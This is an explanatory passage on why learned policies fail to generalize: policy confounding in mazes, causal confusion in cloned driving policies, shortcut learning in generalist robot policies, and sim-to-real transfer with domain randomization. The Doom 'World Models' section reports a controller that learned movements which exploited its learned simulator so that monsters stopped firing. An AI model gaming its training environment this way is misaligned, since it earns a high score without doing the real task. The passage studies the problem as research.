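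Unlike the CoinRun agents, which never saw a coin in the middle of a level during training, the T-Maze agents could always reach the position "at the bottom after a green signal" and had been there while exploring. Suau and colleagues therefore call this a failure of *out-of-trajectory generalization*, meaning that the agent fails on other paths through the same environment. Their example is a robot that fetches coffee by way of a corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with copies.

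### The definition in symbols

A *state representation* Φ(s) is what an agent keeps of a state s. It retains some variables and drops the rest. In the T-Maze, the state consists of the agent's position and the signal, and the trained agent's representation contains only the position. Suau and colleagues say that a policy π confounds a representation if, for some state s and action a,

R_π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R_π(do(Φ(s)), a)

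or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. R_π is the reward under policy π, and *do* again marks values that somebody sets instead of merely observing. At the green goal, the left side is +1, because under its policy the agent only goes there after a green signal. If somebody simply places the agent at the green goal, the reward may be +1 or −1.

In the doctors example, the severity of the illness affected both the treatment and the outcome. Here the common cause is the agent's own policy, which determines where the agent goes after each signal.

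The theory explains why an agent would drop a variable that it needs. A representation is *Markov* if it contains enough to predict the reward and the next state, whatever the agent does. A π-Markov representation only has to do this for the states that policy π visits. Since a policy usually visits only a fraction of all states, a π-Markov representation never needs more variables than a Markov one and sometimes needs fewer. The paper proves that policy confounding is present whenever a π-Markov representation uses fewer variables than the smallest Markov one. Without confounding, the smaller set of variables would predict correctly however the agent had reached a state, so it would itself be Markov, which contradicts the assumption that the smallest Markov representation is larger.

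A representation fitted to one policy can also include variables irrelevant to the task. If an agent always starts in the same cell and takes the same steps, it can infer its position from the elapsed time and choose its actions from that alone. Suau and colleagues cite earlier work in which game agents relied on the timer or on clouds in the background, because both changed as the agent progressed through the level.

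An agent that stores a separate value for every state in a table does not have this problem, because it cannot ignore a variable. Neural networks can ignore variables, which is useful partly because it lets them treat many states as equivalent and so handle enormous numbers of them.

### Learning from older and more random experience

Suau and colleagues compared PPO and DQN in the T-Maze and two other small mazes. PPO is an *on-policy* method, which means it learns from what the current policy has just done and then discards that experience. DQN is *off-policy* and trains on samples from a *replay buffer* of past experience, which includes episodes from earlier policies that behaved differently.

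In Key2Door, the agent has to pick up a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It sees only its position, so it has to remember whether it has the key. In training, it starts near the key and always has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the test, it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent sees its column and row, but its usual path stays in the top row, so it can ignore the row. In the test, an obstacle forces it into the bottom row. Diversion requires no memory, which shows that policy confounding can arise even when the agent sees everything relevant.

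PPO failed the test in all three mazes. DQN achieved the best possible return in both the training and test versions, and kept doing so long after its policy had settled.

That success depended on the size of the buffer. DQN coped with the ice when the buffer held the last 100,000 experiences, but when it held only 10,000, DQN's return in the icy maze fell just as PPO's did. The agents explored less and less over the first 20,000 steps and then stopped. A buffer of 10,000 therefore contains no exploratory experience after step 30,000, while one of 100,000 keeps some until step 120,000. In a longer training run, then, a large buffer may only postpone the problem.

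Continued exploration works without a large buffer. DQN with the small buffer coped with the ice when it kept choosing a random action 10 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 20 per cent of PPO's actions with random ones, its return in the icy maze no longer fell.

Exploration helps for the same reason that moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels does. When a random step takes the agent to the other path, the position rule and the signal rule disagree, and only the signal rule leads to the right goal.

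Random steps help only if they produce such cases, and in Key2Door they did not. Neither DQN's exploration nor the noise added to PPO solved the problem. A later version of the maze, with two actions and a starting point two cells from the key, suggests why. An agent that takes the better action 90 per cent of the time in that maze almost never reaches the cell next to the door without the key, because it would have to walk away from the key at the start and keep going the wrong way for several steps. A T-Maze agent, by contrast, can end up on the wrong path after one or two random moves.

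Exploration also has drawbacks. A robot or a self-driving car cannot safely try random actions near people, and too much randomness can change which policy is best. For instance, an agent that sometimes stumbles should stay well away from a cliff, even if the shortest path runs along the edge. Suau and colleagues say that their remedies are only partial.

### Giving common experience less weight

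Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, looks for a remedy in the learning rule. Many RL algorithms, including PPO, adjust the policy directly. After each action they change its probability in proportion to a score. The score can be the *action value* Q(s, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. It can also be the *advantage*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

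where V(s) is the average value of the state under the policy. The advantage is positive for actions that are better than the policy's average and negative for those that are worse. Programmers normally use it because it makes learning less noisy. Suau argues that it also weakens policy confounding.

Suppose the agent's representation Φ lumps several states together, such as "next to the door with the key" and "next to the door without it". The agent can then estimate only one average value for all of them:

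V(Φ(s)) = Σ P(s′, a′ | Φ(s)) Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over every state s′ in the group and every action a′, and P is how often each combination occurs under the current policy. One of these combinations is the pair (s, a) whose advantage we want. Call its probability p, and let Q̃ be the average value of all the others. Then V(Φ(s)) = p Q(s, a) + (1 − p) Q̃, and subtracting this from Q(s, a) gives

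A(s, a) = (1 − p) (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

The factor 1 − p is the main result. The more common a combination is, the less each occurrence of it changes the policy.

Suau works this out for an agent in Key2Door that stands next to the door and whose representation contains only its own position. The table shows the scores for moving right, towards the door.

| Chance of taking the better action | Chance of having the key | Value with key | Value without key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
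|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

An agent that learns from action values strengthens "move right" by the full amount each time it opens the door. When it arrives without the key, the score is zero, so the failure does not weaken the habit. An agent that learns from advantages barely changes after a routine success but shifts strongly away from the action after a failure. Even an agent that moves at random has the key 83 per cent of the time when it is next to the door, so the correlation exists from the start.

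With unlimited data, learning from action values and learning from advantages would change the policy in the same way on average. But real algorithms learn from small batches, which may contain no cases where the agent is next to the door without the key. Learning from action values then reinforces the habit, which makes such cases even rarer. Using advantages slows this cycle, but the agent still can't learn from cases that never occur.

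Suau tested the idea in the same three mazes, using PPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE. This time, the agent in Key2Door could see whether it had the key. Agents that learned from advantages did well in both the training and test versions of all three mazes, while agents that learned from action values did poorly in the test versions. Larger batches helped the action-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze.

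PPO normally uses advantages, so the result seems to contradict PPO's failure in the earlier study. Suau attributes that failure to normalization. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages within each batch before updating the network, which removes the difference in scale that weakens the habit. When he switched normalization on in Key2Door, the agents failed the test again. A routine setting that few users would think about can thus determine whether an agent responds to not having the key.

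Switching the signal in the T-Maze produced a similar result. After 100,000 steps, agents trained on action values ignored the signal everywhere except at the start, while agents trained on advantages used it throughout the maze. The advantage-trained agents also kept taking a variety of short paths instead of settling on two, so some of the benefit may come from more varied experience rather than from how each update is weighted. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

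### How far the results reach

The three mazes are tiny, and the researchers designed them to produce policy confounding. Each of the 2025 training runs took less than five minutes on a laptop. Suau draws no conclusions about larger environments and says that using the advantage does not guarantee that an agent learns the true causes of reward. His derivation also assumes that the algorithm estimates action values at least partly from complete runs. If a network estimated them from the same reduced representation, the formula would no longer hold in that form. The Invest agents are another reason for caution. They used A2C, in which the first A stands for "advantage", and still ran to their corners.

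There is some evidence of similar problems in larger systems. Suau and colleagues cite work in which well-trained agents controlling simulated walking bodies failed when started from postures that their own policy would not have produced. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues examined MuZero, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. Starting from states that MuZero normally visits, they found that the model's predictions were more accurate for action sequences MuZero was likely to choose than for those it rarely tried.

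Suau counts the MuZero result as evidence of policy confounding, but there may be a simpler explanation: the model may predict unusual actions badly just because it has seen fewer examples of them, without having learned any false rule. Either way, the errors are a problem for planning, because a planner uses its model to judge actions that the agent does not usually take.

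## Driving and robot policies copied from demonstrations

The game agents learned from reward. Many driving and robot systems learn from recordings of an expert instead, an approach called *imitation learning*. Its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, treats the task as prediction. The recordings supply pairs of an observation o and the expert's action a, and training looks for the network settings θ that minimise

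Σ ℓ(π(o; θ), a)

where ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's. The policy gets no reward and does not act at all during training.

This is safe and fairly cheap, but the training data never includes the results of the policy's own mistakes. A good driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from the edge of the road. A cloned policy that steers slightly wrong soon reaches such a view, where it has few examples to copy and may make a bigger mistake. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues dealt with this by pushing their expert's steering off course at random moments and training on the corrections. In another method, DAgger, the expert labels the correct action for situations that the policy's own actions lead to.

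Because of the same difference between recording and use, a policy can learn false rules that fit the demonstrations. Some features predict the expert's next action because they are effects of what the expert has just done. Once the policy is in control, its own actions produce those features. This resembles policy confounding, except that the expert's habits create the correlation.

### The brake light

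*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two imaginary cars that learn from the same recordings with the same kind of network. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both learn to predict the driver's actions well, but the car that sees the lamp learns to brake when the lamp is on. It then fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the lamp stays off until the car brakes.

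An example with invented numbers shows why a policy can learn to rely on the lamp. Suppose a driver repeatedly brakes for 20 frames and then drives on for 180. A policy that copies whatever the driver did one frame earlier is wrong in only 2 of every 200 frames, so it is 99 per cent accurate. But those two frames are the only ones in which the driver starts or stops braking. When the policy drives on its own, it starts without braking and keeps copying that, so it never brakes.

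De Haan and colleagues call this *causal misidentification*, and later writers usually say *causal confusion*. Behavioural cloning learns p(A | X), the probability of the expert's action A given the observation X. The car needs p(A | do(X)), the probability of that action if somebody set the observation by hand. The two differ here because switching on the lamp by hand would not make a driver brake.

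To test whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five standard tasks. They supplied it as an extra number in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, and in Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, they displayed it as a small digit on the screen. Comparison policies had the same networks and demonstrations but no information about the previous action.

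All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The comparison policies approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the policy with the digit predicted the expert's actions better than the comparison policy but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues added these cues themselves, so they also cite a driving experiment where the extra information was a natural input to include. Wang and colleagues compared two policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, only one of which received the car's recent path as input.

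| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted better but drove worse, although the collision counts vary a lot. De Haan and colleagues take this as strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving.

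Causal confusion may not be the whole explanation. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) built simulated robot tasks with a scripted demonstrator that imitates the smooth, varied movements of people. It produces new demonstrations so fast that a policy never needs to see the same one twice, which rules out a shortage of data. Policies that saw the recent past still fitted the demonstrations better than policies that didn't, but could perform worse. They may have been copying the previous action. Another possible explanation is that history adds inputs, which gives a policy more ways to end up in a situation unlike those in training. Park and Levine do not decide between these explanations.

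In their other experiments, they found that a cloned policy's prediction error can be a poor guide to its success rate. They gave policies identical information and changed only the scale of some inputs, for example by multiplying the position coordinates by 10. The training and validation errors were almost indistinguishable, but the success rates differed substantially.

### Finding the real causes by experiment

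Statistical tests on the recordings alone may fail to identify the misleading input. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carries about the expert's action. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the misleading input, the previous action, carried 0.654, so it also looked like a cause. The standard next step is to measure what each input adds once the previous state and action are known. All three then dropped below 0.03 bits, so none of them looked like a cause. The real causes are the car's position and speed, which follow from its previous state and action and so add nothing new.

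Their solution is to experiment, without training a separate policy for each possible list of causes. With n inputs there are 2^n such lists, or more than a billion for the 30 inputs they used in Pong.

1. A single network learns to act on every list. For each training example, a random mask G of zeros and ones hides some of the inputs, and the network receives what is left together with the mask itself: π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G), where ⊙ multiplies each input by its zero or one.
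2. The researchers pick a mask, let the resulting policy act for an episode, and record the total reward.
3. A linear regression estimates how much each input adds to the reward, and the next masks favour the inputs that seem to help.
4. After enough episodes, they keep the most probable mask.

On MountainCar and Hopper, this method selected the correct inputs. After tens of episodes, its policies scored nearly as well as those trained without the previous action as an input. GAIL, which learns by comparing its own runs with the expert's, reached similar scores on Hopper but took about 1,500 episodes. In the Atari games, the input-selection method eliminated the performance loss in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro.

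This requires letting possibly bad policies act and scoring the outcome, which could be dangerous in a car. The alternative is to ask the expert about the situations in which the masked policies disagree most. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games.

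Masking also requires each input to represent one thing. When the researchers blended MountainCar's inputs with a fixed random rotation, the score after 30 episodes was −145 instead of −137, and the score after 20 questions to the expert was −165 instead of −140. A camera image isn't divided into such inputs, and neither is an Atari screen, so another network first had to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which itself lowered performance somewhat.

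Later methods have fewer requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading feature is the previous action, which lets its method work from recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) need only the ability to choose an episode's starting state, with no rewards or further questions to the expert. They prove, under certain assumptions, that their method never hides a real cause. They tested it on two small control problems.

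### Cars that stop and stay stopped

Codevilla and colleagues found a version of the brake-light problem that nobody had deliberately introduced. They trained simulated cars in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on recordings of a program that drives well because it has access to the exact positions of everything in the town. The trained car receives a camera image, its own speed and a navigation command such as "turn left".

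A car waiting at a red light stays still for many frames and starts moving in only a few, so in the recordings a speed of zero predicts no throttle almost perfectly. A policy that learns this rule stops at a light and may never leave, because its speed stays at zero and it keeps applying no throttle. Codevilla and colleagues call this the *inertia problem*. They counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car ran out of time after spending at least the last 8 seconds stopped with no throttle. Removing speed from the policy's inputs doesn't solve the problem, because the policy needs it to judge when to brake or accelerate.

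Training on more hours of recordings, all from a single town, increased the share of episodes that failed because of inertia. Most of the best results came from training on 10 hours of driving rather than 50 or 100. The table gives the percentage of episodes that succeeded and the percentage that ran out of time.

| Test | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Timeouts, 10 h | Timeouts, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
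| Training town and weather, no traffic | 97.3 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New town, no traffic | 66.0 | 72.3 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| New town and weather, no traffic | 90.7 | 55.3 | 4.0 | 42.0 |
| New town and weather, regular traffic | 56.7 | 42.7 | 6.0 | 28.0 |

A test in the training town would have missed the failure. In the new town with new weather, nearly half the episodes failed, mostly because the car ran out of time, although there were no other cars or pedestrians to wait for. Extra data did help slightly, however, in the new town with familiar weather. Chance also plays a part. Of two cars that differed only in their random seed, one ran into other vehicles more often and the other tended to stop for no good reason.

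Codevilla and colleagues blame the data, because most driving consists of a few simple behaviours and each extra hour adds many examples of those and few of anything else. This may be only part of the answer. Park and Levine compared policies trained on 10,000 demonstrations with others trained on 30,000 or 50,000 from the same source, and in two tasks the larger set gave slightly worse results. Networks four times as large did not remove the effect. The effect was small, though, and the tasks involved robot arms, so it hardly accounts for a drop of 35 percentage points in driving.

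The driving study's remedy was to train the network to also predict the car's speed from the camera image. This pushes it to rely more on visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as a clear road or a green light, and less on the speedometer. In the new town and weather, success rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but only from 54 to 56 per cent in regular traffic. The method requires no new recordings or experiments, but some cars still stopped and did not start again.

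### Robots that ignore their instructions

Robot researchers have tried to make their training data less narrow by pooling it. Open X-Embodiment (OXE) combines datasets from many laboratories, with over a million episodes in total. Developers use it to train *generalist* policies, which take a camera image and a written instruction and are supposed to handle many tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave three such policies the instruction "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulator. All three kept picking up a Coke can. The spoon task comes from one of the pooled datasets and the Coke task from another.

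Xing and colleagues call this *shortcut learning*, meaning reliance on features irrelevant to the task, such as the camera angle or the background. They trace it to the pooled data, in which each sub-dataset has little variety and differs a lot from the others.

**Measuring variety and fragmentation.** They examined 27 sub-datasets of OXE. Image-recognition networks turned the first picture of each episode into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. The diversity of a sub-dataset is then

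1 / E[exp(−t‖u − v‖²)]

where u and v are two pictures drawn from it at random, and t sets how close two pictures must be to count as similar. With t = 20, a pair of identical pictures contributes 1 to the average, a pair at a squared distance of 0.1 contributes 0.135, and a pair at 0.5 contributes about 0.00005. A set of nearly identical scenes thus scores close to 1, while a varied one can score in the thousands. *Disparity* uses the same formula with the two pictures drawn from different sub-datasets.

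Every sub-dataset was far less diverse than the ordinary image collections used for comparison. Even DROID, which was designed for variety, fell short by several orders of magnitude. The sub-datasets also formed separate clusters with little overlap, which Xing and colleagues call *fragmentation*. Only 165 of the 182,158 distinct task instructions appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

**Why fragmentation creates shortcuts.** Let u now stand for what matters to the task, such as the object to pick up, and v for what does not, such as the camera angle. Suppose the two are independent within each sub-dataset. If two equally large sub-datasets share no objects and no angles, the angle still reveals which sub-dataset an episode belongs to, and so narrows down the object. Xing and colleagues measure the link by normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated variables and 1 when each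 determines the other. For this case they derive

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of u and v within both sub-datasets, in bits. With one object and one angle in each, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally likely objects and four angles in each, every variety is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. The angle still gives away the sub-dataset, which is one bit of information, but the policy now needs three bits to pick the right object out of eight. It has to get the other two from somewhere else, such as the instruction.

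The same calculation shows why adding datasets can leave the shortcut in place. Extra data helps only if it connects the existing data. With 16 isolated sub-datasets of this kind, the angle determines four of the six bits, and the link rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

Xing and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the link when sub-datasets overlap, which falls to zero when they share all their objects and angles. This bound cannot hold in general, because it ignores how often each value occurs. Suppose two laboratories both use a left and a right camera and both handle bags and cups. One uses the left camera 90 per cent of the time and bags 90 per cent of the time, independently, and the other does the reverse. The laboratories share every object and angle, yet 82 per cent of the pooled episodes pair the left camera with a bag or the right camera with a cup. Overlap does penalise the shortcut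 during training, since a policy that goes by the camera is wrong in 18 per cent of the episodes. Moving a few coins likewise penalised the shortcut for the agents in CoinRun.

The researchers trained three kinds of policy in simulation to put a bowl on a plate. One sub-dataset paired certain bowl positions with certain camera angles, and the other paired different positions with different angles. They then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. With little variety and widely separated angles, the policies never succeeded and moved toward the position that had been paired with the camera angle in training. Widening the range of angles within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, made all three policies rely less on the camera angle and eventually led to some successes. Adding bowl positions also helped every policy except the one that received no written instructions.

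Adding variety can also hurt performance. When the researchers increased the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own angle, so that each angle identified a single task, one policy's success rate fell to zero.

For tests on a real robot, the team fine-tuned π₀, a strong generalist policy, on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all filmed by the right. Both bags were always on the table. They then tested each instruction with the other camera, running ten trials per condition. People watched the videos and scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly followed the shortcut, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

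| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object worked even though the robot still never saw the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. Each camera view now appeared with two tasks, so the policy had to use the instruction to tell them apart. It could still have fit the data while keeping the shortcut, by learning "move the third object if the instruction says so, otherwise go by the camera", but it did not.

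The artificial views came from a program that redraws a scene from another angle, which helps when nobody can collect new demonstrations. Another form of *data augmentation* cuts objects out of the images and pastes them into each other's scenes. This swapping lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. Augmentation requires designers to know which feature is misleading and to have software that can alter it convincingly. Xing and colleagues have not tried augmentation on a dataset as large as OXE or identified which shortcuts the policies trained on OXE use.

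Xing and colleagues point out that developers of some recent robot policies no longer pool all the available data. One group used only 11 heavily filtered OXE sub-datasets, and the makers of π₀.₅ and Gemini Robotics largely avoided OXE and used data collected under tighter control. This fits the theory, though the developers may have had other reasons. Based on the theory, Xing and colleagues advise holding fixed whatever is hard to vary and varying the rest systematically.

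### Removing the demonstrations that cause failure

If nobody knows which feature is misleading, the robot's own failures may help identify it. *CUPID* (2025) tests this with its Bookshelf task, in which a real robot must pull out a particular book. The robot should pull horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book is stacked on top. In the demonstrations, the direction of the pull correlated with the background colour, so a policy could choose the direction from the colour, regardless of whether there was a second book.

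The method, which Agia (2026) also presents in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, runs the trained robot on the task and records which attempts succeed. It then uses *influence functions* to identify which demonstrations contributed to success and which to failure. These functions estimate how a trained network would change if one training example counted for more or less. In Bookshelf, the harmful demonstrations were horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Each was fine on its own, but together they taught the robot to pull horizontally whenever the background was white.

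After the researchers removed half of the demonstrations on this basis and retrained the policy, it succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts. Two other ways of choosing demonstrations brought negligible gains. These methods favoured consistent movements, and the horizontal pulls were more consistent, so they tended to keep the examples that caused the problem.

This approach requires real attempts with known outcomes, including failures, in the conditions where the robot will work, but it doesn't require questioning an expert or guessing which feature is causing the problem. The recordings must also include some of the rarer combinations, because removing demonstrations can only change the balance between combinations that were recorded.

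## Policies trained inside simulators

A simulator shows what happens after a policy makes a mistake, which recordings don't. A robot can drop a simulated block a million times quickly and without breaking anything. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes an OpenAI system that gave a robot hand about two years of simulated practice per hour.

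A simulator's errors, such as floors with too much grip, are the same in every episode, so an agent trained in it can't distinguish them from real physics.

Optimization makes the problem worse because it favours any error that raises the score. Suppose 100 policies are equally good in reality, but the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 25 points too high. With 10,000 policies, it will be more than 38 points too high. In practice, some policies are better than others, so searching through more policies also finds better ones, but the top score is still inflated.

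*Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes several ways a simulator can mislead. It may get the motion of objects or the sensor readings wrong, or include too narrow a range of objects and tasks. It may also count something as a success that would fail in reality, such as a part that reaches the right depth in a slot but would not hold there. As with cloned driving policies, all of these errors grow once the policy acts on its own observations.

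### A copy of Doom in which the monsters stopped shooting

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a simulator that a neural network had learned from the game *Doom*. In their scenario, monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player dodges left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average of more than 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

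1. An agent that moved at random played 10,000 episodes of the real game.
2. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. A second network, with a memory, learned to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones and the player's action. It also predicted whether the player would die. This network could then stand in for the game.
4. A small controller with 1,088 adjustable weights learned to survive in the copy. An evolutionary algorithm tried out many sets of weights and bred new ones from the best.
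5. The researchers put the controller into the real game.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that in some episodes kept the monsters from firing at all. The agent could also make a fireball that had begun to form vanish by moving in the right way, but neither trick works in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a policy of this kind usually leads to states far from the training data, where the copy's predictions are wrong. The controller also received the copy's internal state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. It could therefore learn which movements changed that state so that the copy would predict no fireballs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes the controller as optimizing against the quirks of a neural network.

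### Adding noise to the copy

The copy assigns probabilities to several possible continuations and draws one at random. A setting called the *temperature*, τ, controls how random the draw is by replacing each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/τ). If the copy assigns a 10 per cent chance that a monster is about to fire, that chance stays at 10 per cent at τ = 1, rises to about 16 per cent at τ = 1.3, and falls to about 3 in 10 billion at τ = 0.1.

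Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in the real game. The table gives the average number of steps survived and the spread across games.

| Temperature of the copy | Score in the copy | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
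| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents scored almost perfectly in the copy but did no better than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the copy never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent could not learn to dodge.

Raising the temperature makes the tricks unreliable because the copy no longer always picks the most likely continuation. A movement that used to prevent fireballs will then sometimes fail. But the noise also obscures things that are true of the real game, such as the path of a fireball, and agents in a noisy copy sometimes die for no visible reason. The agent scored best in the real game after training at a temperature of 1.15, which made the copy harder than the game itself. At 1.3 the average score fell, although the agent played more safely and its scores varied much less.

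A designer who chose the temperature by its score in the copy would pick 0.1, the worst setting in the table. Finding the best setting required tests in the real game.

The copy worked as well as it did partly because the game is simple enough for random play to cover most of it. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber recommend repeatedly sending the trained agent back to the real environment to collect new experience, then training the copy on that experience as well.

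### A robot hand trained in many simulators

People who write a simulator by hand can vary its properties directly. *Domain randomization* changes a simulator's physics and appearance at random during training so that the policy can't rely on any one setting. An early example, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), trained a network to locate objects on a table from rendered images with random textures, lights, camera positions and clutter. This variety is meant to be wide enough to cover real photographs. Varying the levels in CoinRun follows the same principle.

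Andrychowicz and colleagues used the method to teach a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. Their simulator was crude in known ways. It applied force directly to the joints, for example, whereas the real hand pulls on tendons. They therefore varied most of what it contained:

- At the start of each episode, they multiplied the masses by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, the friction by 0.7 to 1.3, the damping of the joints by 0.3 to 3 and the size of the block by 0.95 to 1.05. They also changed the strength and direction of gravity slightly.
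- They added noise to the measured positions of the block and fingertips.
- They imitated effects that the simulator lacked, such as slack in the motors, delayed actions and lost tracking markers, and they pushed the block with small random forces.
- For the version that used cameras, they varied the lighting, colours, textures and camera positions.

They also withheld the hand's touch sensor readings from the policy because they could not simulate them well. The policy therefore could not learn a false rule about those readings.

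To see what the variation contributed, the researchers trained separate policies with parts of it removed and ran each ten times on the real hand. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one rotation, or completed 50 rotations in a row.

| Training | Mean successes in a row | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All randomization | 18.8 | 13 |
| No noise in observations | 15.1 | 8.5 |
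| No variation in physics | 3.5 | 2 |
| No imitation of missing effects | 3.5 | 2 |
| No randomization | 1.1 | 0 |

Ten trials is a small number, and the results varied widely. The fully randomized policy dropped the block after one success in one trial and reached 50 in another. Still, the best run without randomization managed only 6. Randomization also increased the simulated experience needed to learn the task from about 3 years to about 100. The fully randomized policy still did much better in simulation than in reality, with a median of 50 successes in simulation, so randomization narrowed the gap between the two but did not close it.

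People had chosen these ranges by hand, with repeated tests on the robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues automated the choice in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Their method starts with a single simulator calibrated to the real hand. It repeatedly picks one property, sets it to the edge of its current range and measures how well the policy performs. The range widens if the policy does well and narrows if it does badly.

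The next table shows results on the block task. The simulated test used the hand-chosen ranges for every policy.

| Policy | Mean in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, tested in 2018 | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| Same policy, tested in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, hand-chosen ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
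| New policy, automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The team had modified both the hand and the simulator between the two tests of the 2018 policy, and Akkaya and colleagues presume that this caused the drop. The third and fourth policies are the fairest comparison because they differed only in their ranges. They scored about the same in simulation, but one did nearly five times as well as the other on the real hand. The last policy trained for longer and with more computing power, so its wider ranges can't fully explain its performance.

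Scores in simulation were even more misleading for the network that located the Rubik's cube from camera images. When it was trained without randomization, its average error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, the best policy could sometimes solve the cube. A fully scrambled cube takes 43 successful moves, counting face turns and flips of the whole cube. In 10 trials with sensors inside the cube that measured how far each face had turned, the hand averaged 26.8 successful moves and completed the full sequence twice. When it relied on cameras alone, it never completed the sequence.

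### How memory lets a policy adapt

Training on many simulators could produce a cautious policy that performs acceptably in all of them but well in none. Giving the policy memory can prevent this. Suppose half the simulated blocks are slippery and half are sticky, and the two kinds look alike but need different grips. A policy without memory succeeds on half its attempts, but one with memory can switch grips if the first fails, so it averages 9.5 successes in ten attempts with the same block.

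Andrychowicz and colleagues gave their policy a network with memory and compared it with policies that had none. On the real hand, the median was 13 successes with memory and 3 to 3.5 without, although the researchers ran these tests at different times and repairs kept changing the hand. In the simulator without randomization, memory made no difference. Five seconds into an episode, the researchers could tell from the network's internal state whether the block was larger or smaller than average, and they were right in 80 per cent of cases.

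Akkaya and colleagues tested whether the policy could adapt by disturbing it over 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took roughly 4 seconds each. When they erased the network's memory partway through, the next flip was slower and the following ones sped up again, even though the hand and the cube had not changed. Disabling a random joint made failures much more frequent at first and then gradually less so, which suggests that the policy was adjusting to the damage, though it never fully recovered its earlier performance.

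In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) treat the simulator as a set of environments that differ in unknown properties such as friction. They bound how much worse a policy trained across these environments can perform in the real world than the best policy for it, and prove that transfer can succeed under mild conditions without real-world training data. They also emphasize the importance of memory.

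### When the real world lies outside the range

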